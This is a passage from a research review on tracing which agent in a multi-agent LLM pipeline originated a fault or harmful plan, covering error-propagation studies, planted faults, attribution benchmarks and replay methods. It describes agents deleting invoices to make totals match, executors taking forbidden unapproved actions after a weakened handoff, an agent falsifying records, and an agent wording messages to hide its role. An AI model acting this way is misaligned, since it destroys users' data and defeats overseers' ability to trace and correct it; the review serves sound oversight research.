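Noticing a problem rarely helped. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or plan. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Correcting the belief doesn't always fix a run either. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) replaced false claims in 141 failed runs of a single agent answering questions about proteins, then let it continue. Only 65 runs reached the right answer. Among runs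 where the error was a false fact, 13 of 36 did.

Wang and colleagues' sample contains only failures. It leaves out every run in which an agent caught a fault and repaired it, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents catch faults in general. Nearly all the runs involved only question answering or programming in closed environments, so the faults were mostly wrong answers, and no real records such as invoices were lost.

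In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in Who&When, a content filter crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of these failed runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25.

In other systems, errors travel much shorter distances before they appear. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, examined 307 failures on two platforms where users assemble pipelines from ready-made parts. The root and the symptom of the failure were in different parts of the pipeline in 32% of cases, and the distance between them exceeded 40% of the pipeline's length in just over 10%. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since Ma and colleagues looked for the earliest decisive error, which can come well after the first wrong assumption.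 Still, in about two thirds of their cases, an investigator who blamed the part where the failure appeared would have been right.

### Planting a fault on purpose

In all of these studies, somebody had to judge where the fault began. Researchers can remove the uncertainty by planting the fault themselves. This is an old practice in engineering, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites a 1997 reference for it. Researchers also don't have to wait for faults that, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), may be too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce on a live system. The known origins can also serve as training labels. AgenTracer, a model that attributes failures, was trained partly on planted faults.

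Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, planted faults in a simulated financial service with seven specialist agents, which handle matters such as fraud, compliance and customer service. They ran each query twice from the same starting database, once clean and once with the fault. For each agent *a*, they scored how far its output departed from the clean run, which gives *H*<sup>(*a*)</sup>. This is the average of three scores, two from AI judges and one from a rule that compares numbers, wording, names and verdicts. They then added up the scores:

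*H*<sub>local</sub> = Σ *H*<sup>(*a*)</sup> over the agents the fault targeted

*H*<sub>global</sub> = Σ *H*<sup>(*a*)</sup> over all the agents that took part

amplification = *H*<sub>global</sub> / *H*<sub>local</sub>

With no defences in place, the averages were as follows.

| Where the researchers planted the fault | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
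| Several agents at once | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| Context that several agents share | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Delayed, or stored in memory | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

When only one agent was faulty, the others accounted for 0.65 of the 0.87, about three times as much as the faulty agent. An investigator who looked for the largest total disturbance would mostly find relays. The ratio is lower in the other rows largely because more agents were targets, which raises the local figure. In the second row, each agent made a small change that reinforced the others. Harm assembled from harmless steps may have no single originator, as with the holding folder.

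These formulas count any departure from the clean run as "harm", whether or not it does damage. Two clean runs of a language model usually differ a little too, and the formulas do not subtract that variation. It could inflate the amplification figure most when only one agent is a target, because the variation of all the others then counts as spread. The rule-based score would also rise if an agent changed its verdict because it noticed something suspicious.

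The fault's location also affected how often it succeeded. A lowered risk rating succeeded in 88% of the queries meant to trigger it, compared with 44% for an altered stock price and 42% for a redirected payment. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to later agents treating a risk rating as evidence of whether the request is legitimate.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, varied how many agents received a planted error directly, using question-answering tasks, six ways of arranging the agents and three underlying models. When the error was in an input shared by all the agents, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. A false line in the billing department's shared notes could therefore do more damage than the same line in one agent's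 input.

Yu and colleagues also used planted faults to test a way of separating a source from its relays. They disabled one agent's function and measured how much each agent's work declined compared with a normal run. Then they subtracted the part of each decline that the agents upstream could explain:

*r<sub>v</sub>* = max(0, Δ*h<sub>v</sub>* − Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *w<sub>vu</sub>* Δ*h<sub>u</sub>*).

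Here Δ*h<sub>v</sub>* is the decline in agent *v*, the sum runs over the agents that feed it, and the weights *w<sub>vu</sub>* come from earlier paired runs. The agent with the largest remainder is the suspected source. If the reviewer's work is worse only because the planner's was, the reviewer's remainder should be close to zero. This method found the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% when the agents' declines were compared without the subtraction. The method needs a normal run of the same task for comparison, which an investigator of a real incident may not have.

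### A model of how a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrowed from the mathematics of epidemics to predict whether a false claim will spread. They set *a<sub>ij</sub>* to 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and to 0 otherwise. The probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t* is *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*). A reader adopts the claim from an agent that holds it with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. Then

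*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)) [1 − Π<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − β *a<sub>ij</sub>* *s<sub>j</sub>*(*t*))].

The first term covers agents that already rely on the claim and keep it. The second covers agents that adopt it now. For each agent, the product is the probability that none of the agents it reads passes the claim on, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one does.

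While few agents hold the claim, the equation simplifies to

**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] **s**(*t*),

where *A* is the table of connections *a<sub>ij</sub>* and *I* is the identity matrix. The claim grows if the largest growth factor of this system, 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), is greater than 1. This gives the early-warning criterion

βρ(*A*) > δ.

The spectral radius ρ(*A*) is the size of the largest eigenvalue of *A*. It measures how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, 2 for a central agent that exchanges messages with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain of any length.

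The criterion is about growth over repeated rounds, so it never gives a warning for a one-way pipeline such as the billing department's. A bad plan can still travel the whole length of that pipeline. If each handoff passes the plan on with probability 0.92, it survives three handoffs with probability 0.92<sup>3</sup>, or about 78%. The shared notes could make the criterion relevant, because an agent that reads in April what another wrote in March can create a loop.

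To test the model, Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to the observed spread in four arrangements of agents. The fitted curves followed the observations closely, with mean squared errors between 0.0008 and 0.0045. The model can therefore describe a spread that has already happened, which is easier than predicting a new one. The fitted β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, while δ was never above 0.025. Since ρ(*A*) is at least 1 whenever the connections contain a loop, the criterion at these values gives a warning for every system with a loop and for none without, which an engineer could work out from a diagram of the system. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

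In one set of experiments, researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of six widely used frameworks, all the agents ended up relying on it, even in some systems that had a reviewer. In two frameworks with a central agent, a false claim reached every agent when it was planted in the central agent, but only 16% in one framework and 10% in the other when it was planted in a worker.

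How the researchers planted the claim made a large difference, though. When they sent a false claim as a plain message, the share of runs in which it reached the final product was mostly at or near zero and never above 46.7%. The two experiments used different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But an agent has good reason to trust its standing instructions more than a message, so a study that plants faults only in instructions may exaggerate how easily faults spread.

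### How a fault changes on the way

A fault may also change as agents pass it on, until it is hard to recognise. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers in a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures, an analyst computes with them, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency without seeing the original documents. Singh and Pawar illustrated the process with a false figure for Boeing's costs and measured how often two checkers caught the planted errors at each stage.

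| Agent | What the false figure becomes | Caught by an AI judge | Caught by comparison with reference figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs of $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | An 8.3% rise in costs | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | A story about supply-chain trouble | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | An approved analysis | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the final report, 23.7% of the errors got past both checkers, though some of these may have dropped out of the text by then. In a second version of the pipeline, with no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the end. Checking after every agent and passing corrections on cut survival to 16.2%, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end. The comparison is biased towards early checks, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. The early checks could also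 use reference figures, which a working pipeline may not have.

A relay can also do harm by weakening a condition. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, ran 1,296 episodes in which a reviewer correctly found that an action needed an approval nobody had given. They varied the record passed from the reviewer to the executor. When the record stated the reviewer's stop directly, the executor never took the forbidden action. When it described the approval as something for someone else to settle, the stop lost its force in 76.7% of episodes and the executor took the forbidden action in 60.8%. In one example, the record described the missing approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

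Those rates do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the kinds of record and their basic setup let the executor proceed when it saw only a caveat. In the example, the request to send the document was there from the start, and the handoff removed the reason not to send it. An investigator who looks only for the first appearance of the harmful action will find the original request and miss the handoff. In one comparison, restoring the stop label alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero.

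### How later agents respond

The main weakness of planted faults is that they may not resemble a plan that a model arrives at itself. A number that a script has raised by 30% has no reasoning behind it. If the billing planner decides to delete invoices, it may give reasons that fit the task, and a reviewer running on the same model may find them convincing. But a reviewer might also refuse an openly destructive plan more readily than it would notice a wrong number. Detection rates for planted errors could therefore overstate or understate how often reviewers would catch harmful plans.

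Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied mistakes that models had made themselves. They gave a second model its own evidence and compared its answers with and without the first model's message. Across five receiving models and five sets of tasks, the receiver answered correctly without the message in 2,667 cases. With the message, it got 297 of these wrong (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination. The message was correct in many of the 2,667 cases, so wrong messages caused errors more often than the average suggests.

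In 77 of 82 harmful cases the researchers examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the sender. This makes the error easier to trace, because it is recognisable in both agents' outputs. Labelling the message as unverified did not reduce its effect on the receiver, and neither did telling the receiver to put its own evidence first. Removing messages is not a solution either, because removing correct ones lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points.

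A receiver can also reject a correct message and introduce an error of its own. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish this from adopting an error and from correcting one. In the terms used for the billing case, such a receiver is an originator even though it received a message on the same subject. The researchers trained a program to estimate the risk of error from the sender's message and the receiver's text. Its score was the probability that it rated a wrong answer as riskier than a right one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Using both texts gave a modest average improvement of about 0.05 over using the receiver's text alone.

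Counting relays correctly requires distinguishing agents that pass on an error or harmful plan from agents that only report it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an AI judge that blamed agents for errors they were only reporting. If the billing reviewer wrote "the planner wants to delete the disputed invoices, and we must not", a judge that looked only for mentions of deletion would count the reviewer as a relay.

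## Reading the logs

Reading the log of a run is the easiest way to look for a plan's originator, because it doesn't require running the pipeline again or preparing special records in advance. People are slow at this, so researchers have tried using language models. To test a model, they show it logs of failed runs and count how often it picks the agent and the step that experts had already marked as responsible.

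### Who&When

Most studies use Who&When (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were answering questions that required work such as searching the web or reading files. The 126 short logs have at most 10 steps each and come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled. The 58 long logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. They average about 50 steps, and the longest has 130.

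Three specialists in AI agents spent 31, 30 and 23 hours marking the earliest decisive error in each run. They sometimes needed information that wasn't in the logs. For example, when an agent had searched a website and found nothing, the annotator had to visit the site to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The annotators were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed these until all three agreed, so the published collection gives one agent and one step for every run, including the runs they had been unsure about.

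Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of showing a log to a model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it judged to be the mistake. In the third, it picked the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake, then split that half again, and so on until one step remained.

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and reading one step at a time worked best for finding the decisive step, at 14.2%. Zhang and colleagues think that naming an agent requires an overview of how the agents worked together, while naming a step requires finding one detail in a long text. On the short logs, a model that read the whole log found the step about 13% of the time, which is worse than the 19% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, all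 three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent-level accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times and a method gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picks the wrong turn. If an orchestrator acts at every second step of a long run, knowing that it was at fault still leaves dozens of steps to search.

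Mistakes about single runs matter less to someone studying many runs together. On the long logs, all three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. A developer could use that result to choose which agent to improve, but it wouldn't help an investigator explain a single harmful run.

Newer models read logs much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 whole logs without the correct answers to the questions. It found the step responsible for the failure in 46.4% of the short logs and 22.4% of the long ones. In the same setting, GPT-4o had found it in 13.5% and 3.5%.

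### What the agents had in front of them

Chen and colleagues argue that the logs were part of the difficulty. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not everything it received beforehand. They reviewed the 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably tell who was responsible from the outputs alone.

The TraceElephant collection contains 220 failed runs with full traces: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single programming agent, but its planning and tool-using parts are treated as separate components. Three annotators labelled the runs. Their first-round agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

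The best method that only read the traces gave a model simple tools to list the outputs of all the steps, open the input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. When the model also had the right answer to the task, it named the agent correctly in 65.9% of runs and the step in 30.3%. Without that answer, the figures were 59.1% and 26.1%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the trace to see which ones mattered.

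| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs lowered step accuracy by 11 percentage points, more than a third of its original value. Without them, the agent was easier to guess than the step, perhaps because an agent's role suggests what kind of mistake it is likely to make.

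Missing inputs matter even more when an investigator wants to know who originated a plan, because that requires comparing a step's output with its inputs. If the log records only outputs, the investigator has to infer the inputs from what earlier agents wrote, and can mistake an agent that passed the plan on for the one that originated it, or the reverse.

Suppose the billing log shows a reader's summary that never mentions deletion, followed by a planner's list that does. The planner looks like the originator, but it may have relayed the step from the file of shared notes, where an agent wrote in March that disputed invoices should be deleted before closing.

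Now suppose the reader's summary does mention deleting invoices, because it quotes an old memo. The script that connects the agents may have cut the sentence about the memo when shortening the summary for the planner. If so, the planner thought of the deletion independently, even though the logs make it look like a relay. Chen and colleagues make the general point that a sequence of outputs shows the order of events, but not what each agent had seen when it acted.

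Chen and colleagues' method also had more trouble locating early mistakes. In Magentic-One's runs, it found the right step in 8% of cases when the mistake was in the first third of the run, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. They suggest that an early mistake, such as dividing the task badly, may cause no visible trouble until much later. This is discouraging for tracing harmful plans, since planning tends to come early.

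### Following an error back through the run

A log lists steps in the order they happened, so a step may appear far from the one it depends on. Several methods published in 2026 first reconstruct these dependencies and then trace the error through them.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CHIEF. A model divides the run into subtasks, lists each agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results, and records which earlier outputs each step used. It also describes what success would have looked like for each subtask. It then works backwards from the end of the run, compares each subtask with its description, and picks out the agents and steps that deviate.

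Many of the steps on this list will only have inherited a fault. To separate them from the source, CHIEF takes each suspect step *x* and examines the earlier steps that fed it, Pre(*x*). It collects the ones whose own faults would account for the fault in *x*:

*S*<sub>cause</sub> = { *x*′ ∈ Pre(*x*) : the fault in *x*′ accounts for the fault in *x* }.

CHIEF attributes the failure to a step if the set is empty, because the step then received valid inputs and still produced something wrong. Otherwise, the fault came from upstream and the search continues there. This test is close to the definition of an originator, with "fault" in place of "plan". In the billing run, the planner's set is empty because it received an accurate summary and wrote a deletion. The executor received a plan that already contained the deletion, so the failure did not originate there.

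CHIEF has a separate rule for agents that get stuck in a loop. The planner is at fault if it keeps giving the same order despite error messages, and the executor is at fault if it keeps failing while the planner tries sensible new approaches.

CHIEF's last rule drops any fault that a later step corrected. This makes sense for explaining why a task failed. But if the reviewer had struck out the deletion the planner proposed, the rule would exclude the planner's fault, and an overseer would probably still want to know about the proposal.

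EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backwards, collecting every earlier step whose output that step used, directly or indirectly. It then goes forward through the collected steps in order, and a model records whether each one introduced, propagated, transformed or corrected the error.

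These labels fit the billing case well. The planner introduces the deletion if the idea is its own, and transforms it if it turns "should not be on file at closing" in the reader's summary into "delete disputed invoices". The reviewer propagates the deletion if it approves the list unchanged, and corrects it if it removes that line.

EMFA calls a step that only passes on an error a carrier, and normally removes carriers from the list of suspects. It keeps a step on the list if the step adds a new error, substantially changes the old one, or makes a consequential decision about how the run proceeds. The planner might stay on the list because rewording the memo could count as a substantial change. The reviewer might stay because its approval, which let the executor act, could count as a consequential decision. In both cases a model has to decide what counts as "substantial" or "consequential",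 so the label "transformed" names the disputed cases between originating and relaying without settling where the line falls.

EMFA also looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then has a model choose among at most four suspects. Much of its accuracy seems to come from the tracing. When a model picked the suspects directly from the log instead, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 29.4% on the short logs and from 32.8% to 19.0% on the long ones.

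Bakish and colleagues' Adaptive Influence Graphs leave more of the design to the model. One agent reads the log and builds a graph of the run, choosing which steps to group together. It connects two steps only if the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way that relates to the failure, and it records what was reused and what effect this had. A second agent checks the graph against the log and has any errors repaired.

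A third agent then starts from a suspicious part of the graph and follows the connections backwards until no remaining connection explains the failure. It may shift the blame to an earlier step only if it confirms in the log that the current step's output contains the inherited error. This check is important because the graph could contain invented connections. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, the third agent answered from the graph alone in only 1.6% of runs.

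Bakish and colleagues got part of the benefit without a graph, simply by grouping consecutive steps by the same agent under one heading, which added no information. On the short logs, this alone raised Sonnet 4's step accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%. Opus 5 gained much less, rising from 46.4% to 48.8%, and the full method brought it to 55.2%. It therefore makes sense to lay a log out well before asking a model to read it.

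### Two newer methods

Knowing where an agent got its information doesn't show that the agent used it correctly. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly reports that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. An investigator who traced the information to its source would find a correct result.

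BLADE examines the handoffs between agents. A model estimates which earlier steps each step depends on, keeping at most two sources for each. It then judges whether the receiving agent used each source faithfully, introduced an error by misreading it or treating a guess as fact, passed on an error already in the source, or corrected one. A final reading of the whole log uses these findings but may reach a different conclusion.

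Guo and colleagues tested the two parts separately. With no extra information, their model found the step in 24.1% of the long logs. Giving it the dependencies between steps raised this figure to 27.6%, and adding the judgements about handoffs raised it to 31.0%. On the short logs, the figures were 50.0%, 51.6% and 54.0%. The total gain was modest, at four more long logs and five more short ones.

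*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) uses fixed rules to select the relevant steps. It starts from the final output and works back through handoffs and distinctive items that recur, such as numbers, identifiers and quoted phrases. The model receives a brief overview of the whole run and details of the connected steps only. *CoLFA* also replaces each repeated passage with a reference to the earlier one. This should make it easy to spot a relay that copied a plan word for word, but recognising a reworded plan still depends on the model's judgement.

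CoLFA found the responsible agent in 69.6% of all the Who&When runs and the step in 46.2% when it used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and was given the right answers. It used about a tenth as much text per run as CHIEF when Luo and colleagues ran both on the same models.

### How far to trust the scores

The table shows results on Who&When in the setting where the method did not have the right answer to the question. This setting is more realistic for an investigation.

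| Method | Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Whole log at once (Bakish and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| CHIEF, as published | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, re-run by Bakish and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 64.3% | 45.2% | 51.7% | 19.0% |
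| EMFA | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| BLADE | Jev | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

The EMFA paper presents its step accuracy as the best so far, but its comparison leaves out the 55.2% that Adaptive Influence Graphs had already reached on the short logs. On the 58 long logs, EMFA got only two more correct answers than Adaptive Influence Graphs, 19 against 17.

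Some published scores were also lower when other researchers ran the same method. With the right answers supplied, CHIEF's published step accuracy is 52.0% on the short logs and 29.3% on the long ones. Luo and colleagues re-ran it with two other models and got 36.5% and 41.3% on the short logs, and 13.8% and 10.3% on the long ones. The change of model may explain part of the drop, since instructions that suit one model may not suit another.

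A second likely reason is that Who&When has no separate runs for developing a method, so researchers may adjust a method on the same runs they use to report its accuracy. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues give a model a list of suspicious steps before it reads the log. They tried several list lengths on the long logs and kept the one that scored best. As a check, they also filled the list with random steps. On the short logs, step accuracy was 31.8% with random steps and 33.3% with carefully chosen ones, so the choice of steps made almost no difference. The choice mattered more on the long logs, where accuracy was 14.8% with random steps and 27.8% with chosen ones.

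Counting near misses as correct raises the scores, but the improvement is smaller than it seems. Adaptive Influence Graphs came within three steps of the right one in 84% of short logs. These logs average fewer than nine steps, so a seven-step window, with three on either side of the right one, covers most of the run. LongRCA is a harder test, with 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. Luo and colleagues' best result there was 23.6% for the exact step and 36.2% within five steps.

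Training a model for the task can help. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name on labelled failures. On a collection called TracerTraj, it found the agent in 81.0% of runs and the step in 63.3%. A language model that read the whole log without such training found the step in 20.5%. These figures are not in the table above because it uses a different collection.

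Models also score higher on planted errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers injected errors into successful runs and kept those that then failed. Without extra help, Guo and colleagues' model found the faulty step in 78.7% of the collection's Magentic-One runs, compared with 24.1% of natural failures from the same system. The planted runs are mostly shorter, which explains some of the difference, but the model still found the step in 52.6% of planted runs with more than seven agent steps.

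Guo and colleagues also found that the software's records could reveal the planted step. Magentic-One keeps a ledger of the orchestrator's instructions, and in 636 of 811 runs the planted step was the only one that didn't match the ledger. They removed the ledger before testing. A method that read it could find the planted step without understanding the run, and an investigator of a real failure would have no such clue.

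### Judging what would have happened

The last stages of CHIEF and EMFA are called "counterfactual attribution" and "counterfactual decisive error verification", respectively. In both, a model reads the log and judges whether the run would have succeeded if a certain step had been different. Neither method reruns the pipeline to test this, though the names suggest an experiment. The EMFA paper acknowledges this, and adds that the human labels in Who&When are also expert judgements.

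A high score on Who&When therefore means that a method agrees with experts' judgments about what would have happened. Nobody has tested those judgments by correcting the marked steps and running the systems again. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they also haven't tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA flags would repair the runs. Chen and colleagues did re-run some suspect steps, which raised their step accuracy to 33.3%.

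Such an opinion can be wrong in the case of the billing reviewer, which would usually have added the deletion itself if the planner hadn't. The log of the harmful run doesn't show this, because the reviewer only approved what the planner had written. A model that reads the log would be right that the planner originated the deletion in this run, but it would probably also conclude that a better plan would have saved the invoices, which would usually be wrong. Because of this mistake, the department might rewrite the planner's instructions and lose more invoices the next month.

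### Disagreement about the right answer

The two main benchmarks define the responsible step differently. When the planner invents the deletion and the reviewer misses it, the responsible step is the planner's under Who&When's definition and the reviewer's under TraceElephant's. A method that named the planner would therefore be right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant. Their scores are hard to compare as a result, and neither directly measures how well a method finds originators.

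Experts also disagree when they use the same definition, as In and colleagues found, so some of a method's "errors" will be defensible answers. Planting errors doesn't entirely remove this problem. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

The agreement figures for TraceElephant give a rough idea of how much this could explain. Krippendorff's alpha is

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>,

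where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement between annotators and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement that chance would produce. If any two different steps count as a full disagreement, *D*<sub>e</sub> can't be more than 1. An alpha of 0.64 then means that *D*<sub>o</sub> is at most 0.36, so two annotators chose the same step at least 64% of the time. The best method that read only the traces matched the final labels 30.3% of the time. Disagreement among experts therefore explains some of the shortfall but probably not most of it. The comparison is only approximate. Chen and colleagues describe dividing the traces among the three annotators in the first round, so it is unclear how many traces more than one person labelled.

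### Whether to believe an agent's reasons

Logs often include an agent's explanation of what it is about to do. CHIEF records each agent's "thought" alongside its actions and uses these explanations as evidence. If the billing planner wrote "the disputed invoices cause the gap, so deleting them will close it", an investigator might take this as proof that the planner had the idea.

But a model also generates its explanation, which may leave out what influenced it. The planner could have read the line about deletion in the shared notes and written the same sentence without mentioning the notes. It could also write that it was following a memo it never received. The benchmarks score only the agent and the step that a method identifies, so high accuracy on them is no evidence that the agents' explanations were complete or true.

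An investigator can check some explanations against the recorded inputs. If the planner mentions a memo and its input contains none, the explanation is wrong. If the notes in its input already contained the deletion, the planner did not originate the plan, whatever reasons it gave. Chen and colleagues also give inputs priority over explanations. They observe that Who&When includes snippets of reasoning but lacks a record of the context in which each agent made its decision.

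However, inputs can't show whether the planner relied on the line in the notes. It might have ignored the line and arrived at the deletion from the gap in the totals. It would still be a relay by the definition used here, because its inputs supplied the plan. But the department needs to know whether removing the line would prevent another deletion. To find out, it would have to run the planner with and without the line and compare the results.

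All of this assumes that the records are genuine. An agent with enough access can falsify them, as happened in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### From failed tasks to harmful plans

The runs in Who&When and TraceElephant failed at their tasks, but a harmful run may succeed at its task. For example, the billing staff asked for the totals to match by morning, and the totals matched. EMFA works out what counts as success from the request alone, so it would have found no failure to trace. An investigator could instead start from the deleted invoices and follow the connections back in the same way, but the scores above don't show how accurate this would be.

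Harmful steps might in some ways be easier to spot in a log than ordinary mistakes. Many of the failures in these benchmarks come from a small misreading of a web page, which is hard to recognise without knowing the right answer. An instruction to delete invoices is more noticeable. Some harmful steps also go beyond an agent's role, and Sun, Li and colleagues' method already includes a rule for flagging agents that exceed their authority.

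Other harmful plans would be harder to trace. In the holding-folder case, neither step looks wrong by itself. CHIEF searches for a single root cause, and its paper leaves open whether it can handle a failure that builds up from several small deviations. The agents in these benchmarks were also only trying to answer questions or fix code, whereas an agent that wanted to hide its part in a plan could word its messages so that a later agent appeared to have come up with the plan.

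Every label in Who&When and TraceElephant specifies a step and an agent or component, so a method built to give answers in this form could not identify a planted document as the source of a harmful plan.

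## Re-running the pipeline with one step changed

To test whether the planner relied on the line about deletion in the shared notes, the department gives it the same input it had that night, minus that line, and asks for a plan again. Because the model's answers vary, the department does this perhaps twenty times, and another twenty times with the line left in. It then compares how often the planner proposes the deletion with and without the line.

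In a replay experiment, the investigator restores the inputs to one step of a finished run, changes something, and lets the pipeline continue from there. Re-runs with nothing changed serve as the control group.

### Five ways to change a step

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, an open-source program from June 2026, treats a run as a series of random draws. At each step, the model draws one of many possible actions given the agent's state, which consists of its instructions, its tool descriptions and all the messages so far. The investigator supplies a rule that scores the finished run from 0 to 1. For the billing run, the score could be 1 if the disputed invoices are gone and 0 if they remain. The program offers five interventions.

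| Intervention | What changes | Example from the billing run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, but the model decides again | The planner writes another plan from the same summary |
| Replace the action | The agent's output | The investigator inserts a harmless plan |
| Replace the observation | The result a tool returned | The reader opens a memo that does not mention deletion |
| Edit the context | What the agent has read so far | The planner's input loses the line from the shared notes |
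| Swap the model | The model, from this step onward | Another model plans, reviews and executes |

Shah's attribution method uses resampling and the latest-step rule, which keeps an early innocent step, such as the reader's, from being blamed. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step run in which the middle step determined the outcome. The method picked the middle step and found no significant effect after it.

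In the artificial run where harm required two steps together, those steps had Shapley shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step had a share of about zero. The shares summed to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. The single-step effects on the same run summed to more than 0.91 because harm that needed both steps was counted once for each.

These tests show that the estimates are right when the run's structure is simple and known. They don't measure accuracy on real failures. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe Shah's method as the closest to the standard of evidence they want, but note that it has been validated only on these two artificial cases.

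### How many re-runs are enough

Suppose the department resamples the billing reviewer 20 times and 16 of the re-runs end in deletion. The estimated probability of harm is 0.8, but 20 is a small sample. Shah reports a Wilson interval, which for a proportion *p* out of *n* re-runs is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. The reviewer might therefore stop as few as 8% of such deletions or as many as 42%.

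A rare refusal is easy to miss. If the reviewer rejected only 5% of deletions, all 20 re-runs would end in deletion 36% of the time. Under the latest-step rule, the department would then pass over the reviewer and blame the planner. Even 20 harmful outcomes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 84%. The department would need about 380 harmful outcomes in a row to raise that lower limit to 99%.

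The number of model calls grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Resampling each of the four billing steps 20 times and running the remaining steps each time takes 20 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 200 calls. A 50-step run would take 25,500. Shapley shares require even more calls, because the number of combinations of steps doubles with every step added. Shah therefore samples random orders of the steps and stops when a set budget runs out.

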